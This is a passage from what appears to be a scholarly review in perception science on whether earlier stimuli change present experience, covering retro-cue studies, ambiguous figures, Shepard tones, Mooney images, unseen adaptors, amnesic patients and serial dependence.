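The remaining defence is that people experience the first offset but never gain access to it for thought or report. This is plausible when someone is distracted or has too much to remember, but less so here, where people attend to a simple display and know what to look for. Michel and Doerig think the defence would also remove the evidence for the feedback theory. Lamme infers that people don't see masked shapes from their failure to report them. If failure to report is no guide, someone with an even more local theory can say that people see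 masked shapes too, and masking no longer supports the feedback theory. The argument is strong against combining the feedback theory with this defence. It doesn't refute Phillips's model, in which people may have brief access to an early experience before they lose it.

### Cues after the stimulus has gone

If a stimulus can become conscious late, a later event might determine whether it is seen. Claire Sergent and colleagues tested this in 2013 with a faint grating inside one of two rings. After the grating had gone, one ring dimmed briefly as a cue, either at the grating's position or on the opposite side. A cue at the grating's position improved people's judgements of its tilt and made them rate it as more visible, even when the cue came 400 ms after the grating. Sergent's group calls this retro-perception.

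*New Evidence for Retrospectively Cued Perception* (Szaszkó, Stolte and colleagues, 2024) lists other possible explanations. The edges of a dimmed ring may interfere less with the grating's tilt, and making people wait for a prompt before answering may have turned a test of seeing into a test of memory. When Szaszkó and colleagues removed the prompt and showed 19 people high-contrast gratings, the cue affected response times but not accuracy. In their second experiment, cues at the right position helped more as the target became harder to see. This fits the idea that late cues help most when the first signal is weak, but it doesn't show whether they help people see the target or remember it.

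In 2016, Thibault and colleagues tried to test whether a late cue makes people see a grating or only helps them remember it. They modelled people's answers as a mixture of guesses and more or less precise reports, and found that a late cue reduced the guesses without making the other reports more precise. This suggests that the cue made some unseen gratings visible. Phillips objects that the model rests on faulty assumptions, and that a cue could instead strengthen a fading memory. A person who had glimpsed the grating and forgotten it would also have to guess. Michel and Doerig leave retro-perception out of their argument because nobody has established whether people experience the grating before or after the cue.

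In *Consciously detecting and recognizing a past visual word after its sensory trace* (Rimsky Robert, Lisi and colleagues, 2026), a written word appeared for 12 to 48 ms between strings of symbols that masked it. About a fifth of a second after it vanished, people heard a word that was either related in meaning or unrelated, such as "porcupine" or "automaton" after "hedgehog". After a related word, they were better at naming the written word and at telling trials with a written word from trials without one. They were no better at saying whether it had been in capitals, or whether it had appeared above or below the centre.

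Hearing a related word seems to have added trials on which people knew which word had appeared without knowing what it had looked like. In the first experiment, after correction for guessing, people got the letter case right on 92.9 per cent of correctly named trials when the spoken word was unrelated, but on only 86.3 per cent when it was related. For position, the figures were 98.5 and 85.7 per cent. This counts against the idea that people saw a few letters and used the spoken word to guess the rest, because they should then also have known something about how the word looked.

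In four further experiments with 72 people, the sound was either the written word spoken aloud or a meaningless noise. Hearing the word beforehand improved both detection and judgements of letter case, but hearing it afterwards improved only detection. Rimsky Robert and colleagues conclude that the spoken word brought an unconscious trace of the meaning into consciousness after the masks had disrupted the visual details.

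This is the best evidence for late access, because the benefit is hard to explain as better memory of something people had clearly seen. It is weaker evidence of late *seeing*, because a spoken word that matches a trace of the written one may feel familiar, and people may infer from that feeling that a word was there. This inference would also improve detection, since only trials with a written word leave such a trace. The higher visibility ratings count somewhat against this explanation, but people who can't say where a word was or what its letters looked like may not mean the same thing by "visible" as people who can.

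A cue that gives no information about the target does much less. In *Retro-cue alerting effects on conscious perception across different levels of target visibility*, Rodríguez-San Esteban, Capizzi and colleagues (2026) played a tone up to 400 ms before or after a faint central grating, in four experiments with 35 people each. Tones before the grating made people more likely to see it. In the first three experiments, where contrast was set so that people saw about half the gratings, later tones had no reliable effect on seeing. In the fourth, where people saw about 75 per cent, a tone 200 ms after the grating increased "seen" reports, but sensitivity (*d*′) did not reliably improve. The benefit was also not significantly larger than in the third experiment. The researchers say the tone may have made people more confident about a grating they had already partly seen.

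### What follows for the role of the past

If experience forms late, viewers of colour phi see the movement only after both discs have been shown. The percept depends on a short stretch of history, and the nervous system must keep a trace of the red disc until it has processed the green one. On this account, viewers really do see a moving disc, though the input at any single moment could not produce that percept.

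On the Orwellian reading, the viewer sees each disc more or less as it arrives, and the movement exists only in memory. Earlier input would still shape what the viewer believes they saw, but it would not change the percept in colour phi or the streams of lines. On Phillips's model, by contrast, the revised state is itself an experience. The viewer first sees something partial and then experiences continuous movement, and that later experience depends on the red disc as much as it would if it had formed late.

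Whether experience is formed late or rewritten in memory makes little difference to the waterfall illusion. The rocks seem to drift for seconds while the viewer watches and describes them, so a false memory of a display that has ended can't be the explanation. The distinction matters more for serial dependence, where the grating has usually gone before anyone answers. Researchers dispute whether the previous grating changes how the current one looks, which fits late formation, or how it is remembered, which fits rewriting.

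## Can earlier exposure settle what is seen in an ambiguous stimulus?

Ambiguous stimuli make it easier to tell a change in perception from a change in memory, because people can report what they see while the stimulus is still in view. A stimulus is ambiguous if people can perceive it in two or more ways while it stays physically the same. The standard example is the Necker cube, a line drawing of a transparent cube in which either of two square faces can look like the front. If someone keeps looking at it, the face that appears to be in front switches every few seconds.

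The two percepts also differ far more than the tilts in a serial dependence experiment. A slight response bias towards "clockwise" may lead someone to set a bar 2° off, but it will not make a person who plainly sees a ball turning upwards report that it is turning downwards. This argument holds only if people see the stimulus clearly each time. If it looks confusing, they will guess, and response bias affects guesses most.

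### Two kinds of priming

Priming, which needs no deliberate recall, covers two quite different effects of earlier exposure, and only one of them bears on experience.

Often the earlier stimulus only makes a response faster. In a 1998 study, Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues flashed a number for 43 ms between strings of random letters, which masked it so well that people did not see it. A visible number followed, and people pressed one key if it was larger than five and another if it was smaller. They answered slightly faster when the hidden number was on the same side of five. Brain recordings suggested that people had already begun to prepare a hand movement in response to the hidden number. The result does not imply that the visible number looked any different, since a clearly printed 9 looks like a 9 whatever came before it.

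The other kind of priming changes what a person perceives. For example, seeing a ball turn upwards may make an ambiguous ball look as if it is turning upwards too. This kind of priming could refute the input-only claim, but an experimenter who finds that people *say* "upwards" more often still has to show that the ball looked that way to them.

### A sphere that stops reversing

Leopold, Wilke and colleagues (2002), in *Stable perception of visually ambiguous patterns*, showed people 450 blue dots that moved as if they lay on the surface of a turning sphere. Nothing in the display distinguished the front of the sphere from the back, so it could equally well be turning up or down. When people watched it continuously, it seemed to reverse direction again and again. The researchers then showed it for three seconds at a time, separated by five seconds of blank screen, and people held down a button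 to indicate which direction they saw.

When the ambiguous sphere was shown with blanks between showings, its apparent direction of rotation almost stopped reversing. For 22 of 23 people, the direction tended to stay the same from one showing to the next, often for minutes, and some people saw no reversal in a ten-minute session. Shorter viewing time could not explain this, because reversals fell much more than viewing time did. A direction was also just as likely to survive a blank of 40 seconds as a shorter one. Leopold and colleagues found the same effect with the Necker cube, with binocular rivalry, and with pairs of dots that seem to jump either up and down or from side to side.

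Several people kept seeing the sphere turn in one direction for minutes and later kept seeing it turn in the other, so they weren't simply returning to a favourite direction each time the sphere reappeared. The direction they had seen before the blank determined what they saw after it, and that earlier percept had come from a spontaneous reversal, not from anything on the screen.

The timing of the reversals counts against another explanation, that people saw the sphere reverse as usual but kept pressing the same button out of habit. When the sphere reversed shortly before a blank, the new direction was likely to survive the blank only if the person had seen it for about two seconds or more. A habit of repeating the last answer should have carried over any reversal the person had managed to report. Interviews afterwards also showed that more than 80 per cent of the people had not known that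 the changes were entirely subjective. They thought they were reporting what a real object on the screen was doing, so they were unlikely to be choosing the answer they preferred.

Another of the group's experiments makes it unlikely that the percept stayed the same because of where people looked. Viewers could look wherever they liked in most of the experiments, so the image on the retina was not strictly the same each time. A defender of the input-only claim could argue that a habitual way of looking might have kept the percept the same. In this experiment, people kept their eyes on a small cross while a rotating star made of dots stayed on the screen, surrounded by randomly moving black dots. The black dots caused motion-induced blindness, so the star faded from awareness several times a minute. Five people saw far fewer reversals when the star kept fading than when it stayed visible,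 much as if the experimenters had been removing it.

The trace behind this effect reflects more than the last percept. In *Multi-Timescale Perceptual History Resolves Visual Ambiguity* (2008), Brascamp and colleagues alternated intermittent viewing, when the sphere appears to keep one direction, with continuous viewing, when it appears to reverse by itself. After a reversal, the latest percept differs from the one that had dominated for the previous minute or so. The latest percept had the stronger influence at first, but its effect wore off within seconds, and then the older direction tended to return. In a review the same year, Pearson and Brascamp described the trace as a sensory memory that can form after a single showing and strengthens over many.

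*Reconstructing a disambiguation sequence that forms perceptual memory of multistable displays* summarises earlier work showing that the length of the gap also matters. After a gap of less than about half a second, people tend to see the same direction as before, probably because neurons keep responding briefly after the stimulus disappears. After a gap of half a second to a second, they tend to see the opposite direction. After the longer gaps that Leopold and colleagues used, they see the same direction again. To produce this pattern only by repeating or avoiding their last answer, people would have to switch strategies twice as the gap lengthened by a few seconds.

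Researchers know less about where the brain holds the trace. *Lesions to right posterior parietal cortex impair visual depth perception from disparity* reports that showing an ambiguous display intermittently stabilised what patients with parietal damage saw, as it did in healthy people. The trace therefore can't be held only in the damaged region. Some brain-imaging work suggests that higher areas influence early visual ones, but several experimenters have looked for the trace in area MT, which responds strongly to motion, and have not found it.

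Deliberately remembering a stimulus can prolong its influence on how a later, ambiguous one is seen. In *Visual Working Memory Contents Bias Ambiguous Structure from Motion Perception*, people saw a sphere with an unmistakable direction of rotation and then one whose direction was ambiguous. Some had to remember the first sphere, and others only had to attend to it. Early on, both groups tended to see the ambiguous sphere turn the same way as the first, but this tendency lasted until the end of the trial only for those remembering the first sphere.

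Other parts of a scene can outweigh earlier input when the two favour different percepts. *When contexts collide* put these influences in conflict during binocular rivalry and found that the images' surroundings had more effect than the preceding input.

### Ambiguous motion

An experimenter can make motion ambiguous by having a pattern of stripes jump by exactly half the distance between one dark stripe and the next. Each dark stripe then lands midway between two of the old positions, and people can see the pattern move in either direction.

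Kanai and Verstraten, in *Perceptual manifestations of fast neural plasticity* (2005), showed people unambiguous motion for a few tens to a few hundred milliseconds before an ambiguous test. People tended to see the test move in the same direction after briefer exposures, which is priming, and in the opposite direction after longer ones, which is a rapid version of the motion aftereffect. The length of the blank between the two stimuli also affected which effect occurred.

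The effect of the earlier motion reverses when that motion lasts a fraction of a second longer, as one would expect if a short-lived facilitation and a slower-building adaptation both acted on the percept. Because the test in such experiments is brief, some people may have been unsure what they saw and guessed based on the earlier motion, but they are unlikely to have followed a guessing rule that reversed with such a small change in duration.

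### Rising or falling tones

The largest effect of this kind is in hearing. A Shepard tone is a chord of pure tones spaced an octave apart, so it has a definite note but no definite octave. When one Shepard tone follows another, people usually hear the pitch move in the shorter direction. A step of half an octave (six semitones) is the same distance up or down, and people hear it as rising about half the time.

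Suppose the first tone has components at 100, 200 and 400 Hz, among others, and the second has components at 141, 283 and 566 Hz. The 200 Hz component could go up to 283 Hz or down to 141 Hz, and both steps are six semitones. If listeners have just heard a Shepard tone with a component at 238 Hz, halfway between 200 and 283 Hz, they tend to hear the pair rise. If the earlier component was at 168 Hz, halfway between 141 and 200 Hz, they tend to hear the same pair fall.

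In *Prior context in audition informs binding and shapes simple features*, Chambers, Akram and colleagues (2017) tested 11 listeners with up to ten of these earlier tones. The final pair of tones was ambiguous on every trial, and without the earlier tones listeners would have given each answer about half the time. Each additional tone made the bias stronger, and after about five of them nearly every answer was the one the earlier tones favoured.

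A single earlier tone lasting 20 ms produced a measurable bias. After five earlier tones, the bias was still significant when listeners waited 32 seconds in silence before the test pair, and in some listeners it had hardly weakened after 64 seconds. It also appeared with chords of random frequencies, so it does not depend on the special structure of Shepard tones. In an online version with 100 unselected people, the vast majority showed a strong effect, including some who could not reliably tell which of two tones a semitone apart was higher.

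The earlier tones came in random order, so listeners had no consistent direction to copy or react against. To produce the bias by choice, they would have had to work out where the earlier tones lay relative to the first tone of the pair, then pick the step that passed through that region. People who struggle with a semitone could hardly do that, least of all after a 20 ms tone. The sounds came through headphones and were identical in both ears, so nothing comparable to an eye movement could have altered the input. The experiment comes about as close as any has to the single pair of occasions, with the same *x* and a different *e*, that would refute the input-only claim.

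The researchers also recorded brain activity with MEG while nine people did the task. They played a series of very short tones between the earlier tones and the test pair to measure how strongly the auditory system responded in different frequency regions. The response was weaker in the region of the earlier tones than in the opposite region when listeners heard the expected direction, and stronger when they heard the other direction. Since the sounds were the same in both kinds of trial, the difference corresponded to what people reported hearing.

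People hear a step through the region where their response has weakened. Chambers and colleagues explain this by how the auditory system decides which parts of successive sounds belong together. Their model groups sounds into tracks, each centred on a frequency that changes only slowly, because a voice or an instrument seldom jumps by octaves. The earlier tone at 238 Hz starts a track there. The 200 Hz part of the first test tone and the 283 Hz part of the second are both three semitones from its centre, so both join the track and the model compares them, which gives a rising step. With two parameters adjusted for each listener, the model fitted most of the results, although the researchers did not try to fit the effects of silent gaps or random chords.

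Something similar happens in speech. *Decoding contextual influences on auditory perception from primary auditory cortex* describes a syllable halfway between "da" and "ga", which listeners hear as one or the other depending on whether "al" or "ar" came before it.

### Pictures that resolve for good

The dalmatian that Cicchini and colleagues describe is a Mooney image, a picture in which every point is either black or white. These images are named after the psychologist who made the first ones by hand in the 1950s. *MooneyMaker*, which presents software for generating them, explains that they are hard to recognise because a viewer can't tell whether an edge is the outline of an object or only the border of a shadow. Once people have seen the original photograph, they usually see the object in the same blotches.

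In *Single-neuron encoding of rapidly learned visual information reshapes human perception* (Armendariz, Blumberg and colleagues, 2025), thirteen people with epilepsy saw each Mooney image for half a second and reported whether they recognised what it showed. At first they recognised 4 per cent of the images. After seeing the original greyscale picture followed by its Mooney version, about twice on average, they recognised 83 per cent, compared with 93 per cent for the greyscale pictures themselves. Ten healthy people showed a similar pattern, and they moved their eyes no more often and no sooner after learning than before.

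The short exposure affects these numbers, because people given longer can solve many Mooney images without seeing the original. In *Insight predicts subsequent memory via cortical representational change and hippocampal activity*, viewers solved on average 56 per cent of a set of Mooney images, taking about six seconds each. The set included only images that at least 30 per cent of people could solve.

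NYU Langone describes experiments from 2026 in which Hachisuka, Shor, Liu and colleagues changed a Mooney image's size, position or orientation. Changing the size made no difference to how much seeing the original helped, but moving or rotating the image removed part of the benefit. If the blotches looked the same as before and viewers had merely memorised which answer went with them, it should not matter where the blotches appeared. The dependence on position suggests that the original leaves a trace of a visual pattern. Hachisuka and colleagues think the trace is in the high-level visual cortex, where activity patterns matched these properties and where electrodes inside the skull recorded the earliest change as people recognised a picture.

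The patients in the 2025 experiment had electrodes implanted to locate their seizures, and the researchers recorded 1,104 single neurons. One neuron in the hippocampus responded to a greyscale picture but responded to its Mooney version only after learning. Using all the neurons that responded to pictures, a classifier distinguished Mooney responses recorded before learning from those recorded after it with up to 75 per cent accuracy. After learning, responses to Mooney images were also harder to distinguish from responses to the originals.

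Some of this might come from the order of events, since the unrecognised image always has to come before the original. According to *Temporal confounds emulate multivariate fMRI measures of perceptual learning*, slow fluctuations in an fMRI signal can then look like learning, and recordings from single neurons can drift too. But drift would not easily explain why the hippocampal neuron changed its response to one particular picture. The behavioural change is also large enough to support the case for a new percept without the recordings. Readers who have solved such a picture know that they can't go back to seeing blotches, though they still know what the blotches looked like.

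### Training which way a cube turns

People can also learn to see an ambiguous figure one way or the other depending on an arbitrary signal. Haijiang and colleagues did this in 2006 with a rotating Necker cube, whose direction is ambiguous in the same way as the sphere's. During training, differences between the two eyes' images and lines that hid other lines made the direction clear. The experimenters paired each direction with a signal unrelated to rotation, such as the cube's place on the screen. On test trials, they removed the depth information, leaving only the signal. After about 45 minutes of training, two of the three signals they tried biased which way the cube seemed to turn.

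Researchers call this cue recruitment, and the procedure is close to Pavlov's conditioning. Unlike most aftereffects, the bias is towards the trained percept. *Cue-Recruitment for Extrinsic Signals after Training with Low Information Stimuli* lists other signals that experimenters have recruited, including surface texture, the colour of the light and the viewer's own movements. A figure's position on the retina and its direction of motion produce stronger learning than its shape.

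The task in *Perceptual memory drives learning of retinotopic biases for bistable stimuli* made it hard for people to fall back on a learned rule, such as "cubes at the top turn left", when they were unsure. A dot moved across the display while the cube turned, and people said whether the front of the cube was moving in the same direction as the dot or the opposite one, so the same percept could call for either answer. Training still produced a strong bias, which was there a day later and resisted training in the opposite direction. Someone relying on a rule would presumably have given it up once the cubes were plainly turning the other way.

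*Absence of Cue-Recruitment for Extrinsic Signals* reports that training did not make sounds, spots or swirling dots that were separate from the cube influence its apparent rotation. If people had been learning a rule about which answer to give, a beep would have been as good a signal as the cube's position, and probably a more noticeable one. So the learning that did occur seems to have changed how people saw the cube. Later experimenters did train people to use some separate signals, but only by making the training cubes less informative, which suggests that the visual system uses such signals when it has little other information.

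### Biases that drift

People can differ in what they see in an ambiguous stimulus without any training. Wexler, Duyck and Mamassian (2015), in *Persistent states in vision break universality and time invariance*, used two families of ambiguous displays, each of which people can see in two ways that correspond to opposite directions. Almost every observer had a preferred direction, and nearly always saw whichever of the two possible directions was within 90° of it. Preferred directions varied greatly from person to person.

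People's preferred directions also changed over days and months, by drifting, jumping or swinging back and forth. Suppose a person's preferred direction is 30° and an ambiguous display can be seen as pointing to either 110° or 290°. The person sees 110°, because it is 80° from the preference and 290° is 100° from it. If the preference later drifts by only 20°, to 10°, the distances become 100° and 80°, and the person sees 290° instead.

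Most of the biases were nonetheless fairly stable, some for up to a year, according to the summary in *Same stimulus, same temporal context, different percept?*. Daily changes in a person's bias for one family of displays also correlated moderately with changes for the other. Measurement error would not produce this correlation, so some lasting condition of the visual system probably affects both.

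For most people, a random walk described the changes well, with each day's bias equal to the previous day's plus an unpredictable step. On this description, the past matters because today's state starts from yesterday's. But Wexler and colleagues did not link the steps to anything the observers had looked at. The drift is therefore good evidence that the same display can produce different percepts in one person at different times because *s* has changed. It is not yet evidence that particular earlier stimuli changed *s*, as the earlier tones did for Chambers's listeners.

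## Must the earlier stimulus be noticed or remembered?

In most of the experiments so far, people noticed the earlier stimulus and could have said what it was a few seconds later. The past might therefore affect present experience only through things people noticed at the time, or only through things they can still recall. These conditions differ, since someone with amnesia can study a picture carefully and not remember it the next day. Someone who never noticed a stimulus can't recall it, but it may still have left a trace. One example is the unseen line whose offset seems to belong to other lines, though its influence lasts only about half a second.

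### Adapting to something unseen

In binocular rivalry, an adaptor can disappear from view while its image still reaches the retina. Several experimenters found that an adaptor left a full-strength aftereffect even if rivalry had kept it out of sight for much of the time. In the 1990s, others got the same result with crowding, in which similar patterns on either side of a grating at the edge of vision make its tilt impossible to tell. People still adapted to that tilt as much as if the grating had been alone.

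Blake, Tadin and colleagues (2006), in *Strength of early visual adaptation depends on visual awareness*, suspected that these results came from using adaptors with very high contrast. Aftereffects grow with the adaptor's contrast but level off at high contrast. Suppose an adaptor with *c* per cent contrast produces a fraction *c*² / (*c*² + 10²) of the largest possible aftereffect, and rivalry halves its effective contrast. At 80 per cent contrast, rivalry would reduce the aftereffect from 98 to 94 per cent of the maximum, which an experimenter could easily miss. At 10 per cent contrast, the aftereffect would fall from 50 to 20 per cent.

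These numbers are invented, but the data followed the same pattern. Blake and colleagues showed an adaptor to one eye and a moving circular pattern to the other, so that people saw them alternately (binocular rivalry). At lower contrast, rivalry reduced both the motion aftereffect and the temporary loss of sensitivity to faint gratings like the adaptor. At high contrast, it reduced neither. Crowding reduced the loss of sensitivity only at lower contrast. In another experiment, five people watched stripes moving left in one eye and right in the other for ten seconds. The longer the right-moving stripes had been out of sight, the less often a still grating seemed to drift left afterwards.

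Blake and colleagues conclude that adaptation reaches full strength only when people are aware of the adaptor. However, rivalry may weaken the signal early in vision, which could both reduce adaptation and make the adaptor disappear from awareness. The correlation therefore doesn't show that awareness itself strengthens adaptation.

The adaptor still had an effect while hidden. When the researchers physically removed it during the periods in which rivalry would have hidden it, the aftereffects were much weaker than under rivalry. Cutting its contrast by about half was enough to match the effect of rivalry.

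A stream of changing patterns flashed to one eye can hide an image shown to the other. In a doctoral thesis, Tsuchiya used this method to hide images, sometimes for more than three minutes, and found that they left weaker afterimages than visible images did. *Effects of Crowding and Attention on High-Levels of Motion Processing* describes how Maruya and colleagues used it to hide drifting gratings. When the test pattern appeared to the same eye as the hidden grating, people still had a motion aftereffect, though a smaller one than after a visible grating. When the test pattern appeared to the other eye, only a visible grating left an aftereffect, and only if the test pattern flickered. The trace of unseen motion therefore seems to lie at a stage where the brain still processes the two eyes' signals separately.

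Aftereffects that probably arise later in visual processing seem to require awareness. *Face Adaptation Depends on Seeing the Face* reports that the aftereffect of a face's identity disappeared when the face was hidden from view, or when people were distracted and failed to notice it. Hiding stimuli in the same way did not interfere with adaptation to orientation. According to *Size Aftereffects Are Eliminated When Adaptor Stimuli Are Prevented from Reaching Awareness*, an unseen adaptor also leaves the apparent size of later objects unchanged. If a hidden signal gets weaker at each stage of processing, as Blake and colleagues suggest, it could be strong enough to adapt early neurons but too weak to adapt later ones.

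### Attraction to what people saw

Serial dependence seems to occur only when people saw the earlier stimulus. In *Serial dependence in perception requires conscious awareness*, Kim, Burr and colleagues (2020) showed 16 people two gratings at right angles, one to each eye, for three-quarters of a second, and asked them to set a line to the tilt they saw. One eye then received a test grating tilted 10° from the one it had just received, and people matched that too. Their answers shifted 2° towards that eye's first grating if they had seen it, but did not reliably shift in either direction if rivalry between the eyes had hidden it. When it was hidden, the grating they had seen instead was 80° away from the test, too different to have much influence.

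Kim and colleagues conclude that a stimulus must reach awareness to bias later perception. But participants reported the tilt of every grating they saw and of none that they didn't see, and people's answers tend to be biased towards their previous answers. The unseen gratings may have had no effect because participants hadn't judged their tilt.

In *Spontaneous repulsive adaptation in the absence of attractive serial dependence*, Fornaciai and Park showed 28 people an inducer, a cloud of 12 or 24 dots, for 50 ms. The participants did not have to judge how many dots it had. About a second later, they compared a cloud of 16 dots with another cloud. The 16 dots seemed more numerous after 24 dots than after 12, so the inducer attracted the judgement. When a pattern of small squares masked the inducer 65 ms after it appeared, the effect reversed, and the 16 dots seemed less numerous after 24 dots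 than after 12. Another 28 people showed the same reversal when the two clouds they compared appeared side by side, which made memory less important.

The masking pattern can weaken attraction just by being an extra stimulus. When it came half a second after the inducer, too late to hide it, the attraction was no longer significant. This doesn't explain the repulsion, which appeared only with the early mask. Fornaciai and Park think that a mask shown after the inducer blocks feedback from higher visual areas but not the first wave of activity. On this view, the first wave causes repulsion, which is normally hidden by the attraction that feedback causes. A mask shown just before the inducer should weaken the first wave too, and with 25 people it left neither attraction nor reliable repulsion.

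This fits the two-stage view of serial dependence, and similar results exist for motion. Fornaciai and Park cite a 2011 experiment in which motion lasting only 25 ms left an aftereffect that was strongest when people couldn't tell which way it had gone. It is less certain that the dots in Fornaciai and Park's own experiments were invisible. They chose the timing of the mask because 14 other people had rated the dots hardest to see at that delay, but those people, and the people in the main experiments, may sometimes have seen them.

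They also warn that other ways of hiding a stimulus may have different effects. In Kim's experiment, for example, the hidden grating left no repulsion. People had to set a line before the test grating appeared, so a weak aftereffect may have faded by then.

### Seen but not attended to

People can see something without paying it much attention, and the evidence on whether attention to the earlier stimulus matters for serial dependence looks contradictory. Fischer and Whitney found a pull only from the stimulus they had cued, but the pull from the number of dots in the previous display was *stronger* when people had a hard task at the same time. In a 2019 experiment by Fritsche and de Lange, which Cicchini and colleagues review, people judged the tilt of a grating after judging either the tilt or the size of the previous one. The earlier tilt had more influence if they had judged it, but it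 still had some if they had judged only size.

The weighted-average model can explain much of this if inattention makes the internal signal noisier. In the earlier example, both signals had a noise of 10° and the gratings differed by 10°, so the previous grating had a weight of 0.33 and the bias was 3.3°. If people ignore only the previous grating and its noise doubles, the weight falls to 100 / (400 + 100 + 100) = 0.17 and the bias to 1.7°. If a second task distracts them on every trial, both noises double, so the weight rises to 400 / (400 + 400 + 100) = 0.44 and the bias to 4.4°. Fischer and Whitney's cue took attention away from some earlier stimuli, while the hard task in the number experiment took it away from both the earlier and the present ones.

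Schädlich, Kristjánsson and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying effects of inattention on serial dependence in numerosity and orientation judgments*, tested the effect of a distracting task in three experiments, one on number and two on tilt. Serial dependence was stronger with the distracting task in all three. In their best model, which had more parts than a weighted average of two stimuli, the previous answer attracted the present one whether or not people were distracted. The previous stimulus repelled the present answer only when people gave the judgment their full attention and the stimuli were clear. The average of all the stimuli so far attracted the present answer only when people were distracted.

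On this account, distraction strengthens the overall pull partly because it removes an opposing push. Schädlich and colleagues caution that the model could not cleanly separate the pull of the last answer from that of the average in the distracting condition.

Stimuli that people try to ignore can bias later judgements in the opposite direction to stimuli they look for. In *The effects of visual distractors on serial dependence*, Houborg, Pascucci and colleagues (2023) tested how distracting lines affect later judgements. Schädlich and colleagues summarise the result as a bias away from the distractors. So a stimulus can influence the next judgement without full attention, but attention affects the strength of that influence and can affect its direction.

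### What people with amnesia show

Recall depends heavily on the hippocampus and neighbouring parts of the medial temporal lobe. People with damage there forget new events quickly, often within minutes. If earlier exposure affects them as strongly as it affects healthy people, the effect doesn't depend on remembering the exposure.

Savoy and Gabrieli reported in 1991 that the McCollough effect is present in amnesia. So even an aftereffect that can last for months does not seem to need a memory of looking at the coloured stripes.

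The most detailed evidence concerns black-and-white Mooney images, which people can interpret after seeing the original photograph. In *One-trial perceptual learning in the absence of conscious remembering*, Squire, Frascino and colleagues tested five patients with damage to the hippocampus or a larger part of the medial temporal lobe, and 11 healthy people of similar age. Each person tried to name 40 degraded images, each followed by an intact picture. For half of the images, this picture was the matching original, and for the other half it showed something else. They tried to name the same degraded images again after one day, seven days and 5.4 months, without seeing the originals again.

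At first, the patients named 23 per cent of the images and the healthy people 27 per cent. Later, both groups did much better with images whose originals they had seen, and the patients gained as much as the healthy people at every delay. Only the healthy people's gain shrank over the months. Squire and colleagues think that the healthy people at first remembered some of the answers, and that this extra help later faded.

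The patients remembered little of what had helped them. In a separate session, the researchers showed people 40 new degraded images. A week later, they mixed these with 40 unfamiliar ones and asked people which they had seen before. The healthy people scored 86 per cent and the patients 61 per cent, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Of the five patients, G.P. had the most extensive damage and the worst memory but gained the most from seeing the originals.

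Five patients is a small group, so a modest difference from healthy people could have gone undetected. But G.P.'s result makes it unlikely that the patients learned by using their remaining memory. It also suggests that the learning does not require a healthy hippocampus, so in the recordings where a neuron in the hippocampus began to respond to a Mooney image after learning, the neuron may have been registering that the person now recognised the picture.

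As with other tests of implicit memory, people might get better at naming a picture without seeing it differently. Seeing a photograph of a camel could make the word "camel" come to mind more easily a week later, and someone who is unsure might then guess it. Healthy people probably did benefit in this way in an older test, which used fragmented drawings of a few objects. The amnesic patient H.M. improved on that test after an hour without remembering that he had taken it, but healthy people improved far more. Squire and colleagues used many more images and longer delays to make such guessing less useful. Their patients were also as confident in their answers as healthy people. The evidence that the images looked different to the patients comes partly from the experiments with healthy viewers, in which moving or rotating the image removed some of the benefit.

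The patients consciously saw the original photographs, so their results don't show whether the earlier stimulus must have been noticed. The experiments with hidden adaptors answer that question for some aftereffects, and we wouldn't expect people to recall a grating they never saw.

### Repeated colours in a search

Healthy people also show effects of stimuli they can't recall. In a task used by Maljkovic and Nakayama (1994), people look for the one item whose colour differs from the others, without knowing beforehand which colour it will be. They find it faster if it has the same colour as the target on the previous trial. These effects add up over about five to eight trials. Maljkovic and Nakayama describe the process as "machine-like and passive".

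In later experiments, they interrupted the search and asked people about earlier targets. Explicit memory of the targets faded much sooner than the speeding-up, so people were still faster with a colour they could no longer report. The speeding-up was gone after a 90-second pause.

Some researchers nevertheless explain the effect by retrieval from memory. *Response retrieval in a go/no-go priming-of-popout task* describes their proposal that when someone picks out an item, the visual system checks it against stored information about the last target, and a match speeds the response. This is compatible with the poor recall, because the person need not be aware of the check. The two accounts differ more on whether the repeated colour helps people find the target or confirm it. A 2008 experiment by Becker suggests that it helps them find it, since people's eyes moved to a target sooner when its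 colour repeated.

Neither account implies that a red target looks redder the second time. This kind of priming is good evidence that an earlier stimulus can have an effect without being recalled, but weak evidence that it changes how things look.

### Effects that depend on working memory

Serial dependence is a harder case, because some of it clearly involves working memory. The attraction often grows while people hold the stimulus in mind, and other demands on memory can strengthen it too.

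Markov, Tiurina and Pascucci (2024), in *Serial dependence: A matter of memory load*, had people reproduce the tilt of a grating on every trial. On every second trial, they also had to remember a set of abstract shapes until after they had answered. In the second experiment, with 17 people, the previous grating pulled answers by 0.96° on trials without shapes and 1.81° on trials with them. The pull was 2.21° when the three shapes all differed and 1.38° when they were identical and so easier to remember.

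The memory load seems to do more than add noise. Remembering shapes did make the answers more scattered, with a standard deviation of 7.0° instead of 6.3°, and the weighted-average model predicts more attraction when the present signal is noisier. But if these standard deviations measure the noise, the model predicts that the bias would grow by only about a quarter, and it nearly doubled. In the first experiment, with 21 people, the bias rose from 0.92° to 1.44° with no reliable change in scatter.

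Markov and colleagues also say that a high load on the *previous* trial reduces serial dependence, as expected if the trace needs working memory capacity, but the evidence for this is weaker. The peak effect did not differ reliably between high and low load in either experiment, though in the second, the previous grating affected a narrower range of tilts after a high load.

Zerr, Gayet and Van der Stigchel (2024), in *Memory reports are biased by all relevant contents of working memory*, found a bias in people's reports that must arise in memory. Across their experiments, 330 people saw four gratings one after another, each followed by a noise mask, and then learned which one to report. In the largest experiment, with 148 people, answers shifted by about 2° towards similar gratings that had come earlier in the sequence, and by about as much towards similar gratings that had come later. A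 grating that appears after the target and its mask have gone can hardly have changed how the target looked.

The pull depended on which gratings people needed to remember. When people learned from a cue beforehand that only gratings of one colour could be the target, gratings of the other colour repelled their answers. Without the cue, gratings of both colours attracted answers. Zerr and colleagues suggest that people average similar items held in memory, and that ordinary serial dependence may be another example of this averaging.

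The suggestion is plausible for answers that people give after a delay. But people in the experiment had to remember all four gratings, whereas people in a serial dependence experiment can forget each stimulus once they have answered. Accurate memory is also not enough to produce the pull, which was weaker in Stein's encephalitis patients even though they were as precise as healthy people.

Serial dependence in judgements of faces shows a similar link with memory. Mei, Chen and Dong (2019), in *Working Memory Maintenance Modulates Serial Dependence Effects of Perceived Emotional Expression*, had people compare two faces and say which was happier. The face from the previous trial significantly attracted their judgement when they had to remember the first face for about two and a half seconds, but not when the gap was much shorter. But the effect in the shorter condition went in the same direction,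 and with about 15 people the experiment could have failed to detect a real effect.

None of these experiments required people to think back to the previous trial. Even if working memory holds a trace of the earlier grating, people don't have to recall the grating deliberately for it to influence them.

### Does a trace count as memory?

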